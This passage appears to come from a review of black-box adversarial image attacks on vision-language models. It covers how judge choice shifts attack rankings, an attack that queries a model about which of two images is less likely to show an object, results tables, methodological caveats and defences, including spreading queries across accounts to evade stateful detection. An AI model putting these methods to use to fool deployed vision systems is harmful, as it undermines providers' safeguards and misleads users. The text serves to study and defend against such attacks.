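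The comparison between methods changed much less between judges. Starting PRAFAttack from SPARK's output instead of random noise improved its success by 3.7 to 5.9 points under the first judge and 2.9 to 4.4 under the second. The average score rose by about 0.03 under both. The second judge was more lenient and already counted most of the captions as successes, so there were fewer failures left to convert.

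Kwak and colleagues found even larger differences when they gave captions from Gemini 2.5 Flash to three judges, all with a threshold of 0.5. They compared their own attack, SAGA, with M-Attack and the related FOA-Attack. SAGA matches the embedding of a target sentence and concentrates on regions that an open model attends to.

| Judge | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 35% | 49% |
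| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25% | 27% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 20% | 26% |

SAGA came first under every judge, but the order of M-Attack and FOA-Attack varied. A lead of one or two points may therefore depend on the choice of judge, but the larger leads in these studies are more likely to hold. M-Attack-V2 used GPT-6.1 Sol as its judge and also as one of the models it attacked. The judge reads only text, so the altered images can't fool it directly, but a model might rate its own descriptions differently from other models' descriptions.

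Counting keywords is a partial check, and its results depend on the threshold. For M-Attack-V2, people wrote a few keywords for each target picture, and the judge counted how many the caption matched. On GPT-6 Astra, 69% of captions matched at least a quarter of the keywords, 50% matched at least half, and 20% matched all of them. The one-quarter threshold lets in many accidental matches, since Zhao and colleagues' largely ineffective attack scored 14% on it.

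Scoring captions by keyword matches instead of similarity can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On GPT-5, VISTA-Victim beat M-Attack by one point on the judge's similarity score, but only 39% of its captions matched at least two of the three keywords, compared with 63% for M-Attack. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, VISTA-Victim led by four points on similarity but trailed on keywords, with 29% against 55%. VISTA-Victim led clearly on both measures only on Claude.

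## Asking the model which image it is less sure about

A general vision-language model returns only text, but an attacker can send it two versions of a photograph and ask which one is less likely to show, say, a fish. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) builds an attack on this idea. The attack needs no scores and no surrogate model, though it works better when it starts from an image that the attacker has already optimised on other models.

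### Stated numbers are too coarse

An attacker can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but Zhang and colleagues found that the answers were mostly 0, 5 or 95. A change that lowers the model's probability of "fish" from 0.98 to 0.91 will usually leave the answer at 95, which gives the search no more guidance than an unchanged caption would.

Studies of text questions found similar patterns. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) reports that GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 on half of the examples in 12 datasets. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Having so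 many identical answers is a problem for an attacker because they don't show which image the model is less sure about. Overconfidence alone wouldn't be a problem, because adding 60 points to every answer leaves the order of the images intact.

The confidence score a model states may also depend little on the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes tests in which Qwen3-VL-8B first described what it saw and how it reasoned, then scored its confidence in each from 0 to 10. When the researchers varied parts of what the model had written, the distribution of its visual confidence scores barely changed in roughly 64% to 73% of cases.

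Comparisons work better. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model which of two images was less likely to show the object, its answers followed its logits well enough to guide a search. Shrivastava and colleagues had found something similar with text. They asked five models which of two questions they were more confident they had answered correctly, then turned many such choices into scores with methods like the Elo ratings used in chess. On 14 sets of multiple-choice questions, these scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than directly stated numbers did. The average gain was a modest 3.5% on their main measure, the model's accuracy when it may skip the questions it is least sure of.

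### Why an order is enough

The attack borrows its random search with blocks of colour from *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which keeps a new image only if its loss is lower than the best so far. The size of the improvement doesn't affect the decision, so doubling the loss or taking its logarithm would leave every decision the same. The search could therefore run without the loss values, given a correct answer each time about which image has the lower loss.

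Invented figures show the difference between the two questions. Each new square goes on top of the best image so far:

| Image | Probability of "fish" | Stated confidence | Lower than the best so far? | Kept by comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 95 | | |
| Square 1 | 0.96 | 95 | yes | yes |
| Square 2 | 0.97 | 95 | no | no |
| Square 3 | 0.91 | 95 | yes | yes |
| Square 4 | 0.93 | 95 | no | no |

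A search guided by the stated number rejects all four squares because each one produces a tie, while one guided by correct comparisons gets down to 0.91.

Real comparisons are sometimes wrong. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, analysed a search whose comparisons are always more likely right than wrong, but become less reliable as the two values get closer. In the case that corresponds to ordinary measurement noise:

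chance of the right order ≥ 1/2 + the smaller of (a cap) and (a constant × the difference between the two values)

They proved that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. A search that uses noisy numerical values can't improve on this rate. The proof covers only strongly convex functions, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) reviews later work that extends such results to other smooth convex functions, but the loss of a neural network isn't convex. The result also concerns noisy values. The log probabilities that some services return contain almost no noise, so the theorem gives no reason to expect comparisons to work as well as log probabilities.

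A wrong comparison can make the search reject a good square, which wastes a query, or accept a bad one, which does more damage because every later comparison then starts from a worse image. Suppose one proposal in ten is an improvement and the model orders the images correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 proposals, the search accepts 8 of the 10 good squares and 18 of the 90 bad ones, so more than two-thirds of the accepted changes are harmful. The search can still progress if most of the errors involve nearly tied images, because those errors do little harm.

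Zhang and colleagues suggest asking several times and taking a majority vote. If each answer is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a vote of three is right 78% of the time but takes three times as many queries. Voting doesn't help when the error is systematic, as with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which consistently picked the first image even when the researchers swapped the two. An attacker could catch this by asking in both orders and keeping the new image only if the model picks it both times.

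### What the comparison minimises

The question names only one object, "fish", so the search minimises the model's confidence in that fixed label rather than the margin between it and the next most likely object. Fixing the label does avoid one problem with Microsoft's captioning service, where the confidence score was for whatever caption the service had just returned.

The attack succeeds if the model answers "no" to a separate question, whether the image contains a fish. If "yes" and "no" share nearly all the probability, lowering the probability of "yes" also lowers the margin between the two answers, as in any two-class classifier, so the objective fits the test well. But the attack can succeed without making the model name anything else, and the model's free description of the same image might still mention a fish.

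A steady fall in confidence also doesn't guarantee that the answer is about to change. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, used full access to four vision-language models to change confidence without changing any character of the answer. They altered each pixel by at most 8/255, lowering confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones. Before the attack, a right answer had more confidence than a wrong one in 72% to 83% of pairs, taking the median of seven ways of reading confidence. Afterwards the figure was 9% or less for every model and set of questions. Most of the effect remained even when they also kept the probabilities of all the possible next tokens close to their original values. However, they used gradients to look for such images, and a search with random squares may rarely find one.

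For a targeted attack, the attacker has to ask which image is more likely to contain the target object but not the original one. This question is more complicated and closer to a margin, since it rewards raising one label and lowering another. The Qwen and Llama models couldn't answer it reliably, and targeted attacks using only their text failed. Stronger models could answer it, and the largest gain was on GPT-5 mini, where success rose from 70.1%, presumably the rate for transferred images, to 79.0%.

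### Results and the cost of losing log probabilities

Zhang and colleagues used 57 ImageNet photographs that every model recognised correctly before the attack. They allowed 1,000 queries per image and changes of up to 32/255 to each colour value. Some of the models also return log probabilities for the words of an answer, so the researchers could run the attack with those for comparison. The table shows success rates for untargeted attacks.

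| Model | Comparisons | Log probabilities | Transferred image alone | Transferred image, then comparisons | Transferred image, then log probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 93.0% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 96.5% | 68.4% | 71.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 82.5% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 92.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.3% | 45.6% | 57.9% | 71.9% | 84.2% |
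| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% | 10.5% | 63.2% | 70.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | not available | 71.9% | 80.7% | not available |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | not available | 35.1% | 59.6% | not available |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | not available | 49.1% | 56.1% | not available |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | not available | 31.6% | 64.9% | not available |

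Text alone fooled every model on some images. But with only 57 photographs, each image changes the rate by 1.75 percentage points, and a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±13 points.

Across the six models that return log probabilities, the average success rate was 69% with them and 30% without. Both searches presumably used the same rule to keep or reject images, and that rule uses only the order of the two values. If so, most of the difference comes from the model ordering the images wrongly when asked to compare them. The gap was 88 percentage points on the smallest Qwen model, which could hardly compare images, and 35 on the largest.

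On Llama-3.2-90B, unlike the other models, comparisons broke more images than log probabilities did (16 of 57 against 6), although log probabilities should give a more accurate order. Saturation may explain this. If the model gives "yes" a probability very close to 1, its logarithm may round to zero for every image, so the search cannot rank them, while a model that sees both images together can still report a difference. When the search started from transferred images, which probably begin with lower confidence, log probabilities did better than comparisons (80.7% against 70.2%), which fits this explanation. A fault in one of the runs would also explain the result.

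The experiment lacks a control with random squares and no feedback. Such squares can be effective against ordinary classifiers. When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked VGG, an older ImageNet classifier, the median successful attack took one query, so the random stripes they start from were often enough, even though they allowed less than half as much change to each pixel. Vision-language models seem harder to fool this way. The smallest Qwen model gave the search almost no guidance, and the attack succeeded on only three images. But that search mostly stayed where it was, while a proper control would try 1,000 different random patterns. Without that control, it's hard to tell how much of the 14% on Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, came from the comparisons.

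### Starting from a transferred image

For the last three columns of the table, Zhang and colleagues first optimised each photograph on three CLIP models. Comparisons then raised the average success rate over all ten models from 61% to 71%. Most of that gain came from a few models. On Claude Opus 4, successes rose from 18 to 37, so the search succeeded on 19 of the 39 images on which transfer had failed. When it started from clean photographs, it succeeded on 15 of 57. The images left after a failed transfer are presumably harder, so the better starting point must have helped a good deal. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, comparisons succeeded on only one of the 14 remaining images.

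Losing access to log probabilities also weakens an attack less when it starts from a transferred image. On the six models that return log probabilities, the average gap between attacks with and without them shrank from 39 points to 16. Hiding log probabilities therefore gives a provider less protection against an attacker who has surrogate models.

Transferred images worked much better on the two GPT models than on the three Claude models, and the researchers suggest that OpenAI's image encoder resembles the open CLIP encoders. That may have been true of those models, but the newer tests in the previous section had more success on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on any of the GPT-6 models.

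### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that better models are more vulnerable because they are better at expressing their confidence. The Qwen results support this, since success rose from 3 images to 12 to 27 as the models got larger, which is too steep to be chance. But when the attack used log probabilities instead, the largest Qwen model was the hardest of the three to fool. So the larger model doesn't seem to be more fragile, but its answers guide the attacker better.

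The pattern doesn't extend much further. The number of successful attacks on the two Llama models differs by a single image. Among the Claude models, the small Haiku 3.5 was the easiest to fool, at 45.6%, compared with 14.0% for Sonnet 3.7 and 26.3% for Opus 4. GPT-5 mini was harder to fool than the older GPT-4o mini, though that difference could be chance. The attack only works on models that can compare two images, but among those models, other differences seem to matter more.

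*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) offers some independent support for the idea that larger models report their confidence more consistently. When the researchers reworded the request, the confidence numbers from larger language models changed less. This consistency makes self-reports more useful to an attacker, but the result is for absolute numbers on text questions, not comparisons between images.

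Results are similarly mixed for transfer attacks, which don't depend on a model's skill at comparing images. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested an attack that alters both a photograph and its caption. The model is then asked whether the two match. The attack succeeded on about 73% of pairs against both GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, but on only 35% against GPT-5 nano and 50% against GPT-5 mini. The GPT-5 models were harder to fool, but GPT-5 mini was easier to fool than the smaller GPT-5 nano. A larger model can evidently be more vulnerable for reasons other than better self-reports.

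The newest models in the comparison study, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models from late 2026. Those models are probably much better at spotting small differences between images, which would help the search, but they may also be harder to fool, so the success rate could go up or down.

### Coloured shapes over the fish

The limit of 32/255 is large, twice that in the recent transfer attacks and eight times that in the ImageNet tests of defended classifiers. A larger limit usually helps an attacker, though not always. When Zini and colleagues raised the limit in their targeted attacks, success generally rose, but on Phi-3.5-Vision it stayed around 2%.

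At 32/255 the squares are plainly visible. The published example attacks one of OpenAI's small models. The model's reply to the first comparison includes the phrase "a purple square overlay obscures the central area", which is where the fish is. Its reply to the sixth mentions a large green shape and "added occlusion". The search kept four of the first six changes. With Square Attack's default settings, the first squares can be 50 pixels wide in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, big enough to cover much of a fish.

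Some of the successes may therefore be closer to covering the object than to exploiting a flaw in how the model processes images. The squares can't hide a fish completely, because a change of 32 levels is only an eighth of the full range. It tints the picture and leaves strong edges visible, but it could hide faint detail such as scales. The model's explanations are weak evidence too, because the prompt told it to give its choice first and the reason afterwards. Unless the model had reasoned privately beforehand, it wrote the explanation to fit a choice it had already made.

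In the end, the model took the fish for part of a human body. That is a real mistake if a person can still see the fish, so the simplest check would be to ask people what they see in the final images. Repeating the attack with limits of 8 and 16 levels would also help and make the results comparable with other attacks.

### Defences

Zhang and colleagues propose training models to refuse questions that could guide an attack. This would be awkward with images, since people have ordinary reasons to ask which of two photographs shows something more clearly. They also suggest looking for long runs of similar queries. As *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) points out, this is simpler with images than with text, because similar images lie close together in pixel space, but an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. The comparison attack is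 unusually conspicuous in that every request contains two nearly identical images. A provider could count such requests without matching them against earlier traffic.

Another option is to make the model less sensitive to the squares. The attack-trained image encoder that Malik and colleagues built for LLaVA might do this, and it would work whatever question the attacker asked. But they tested it with changes of up to 4/255 and 8/255, so it might not work at 32/255.

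This attack does not work against a captioning service that accepts one image per request and no instructions, because the attacker cannot ask the model which image it is less sure about.
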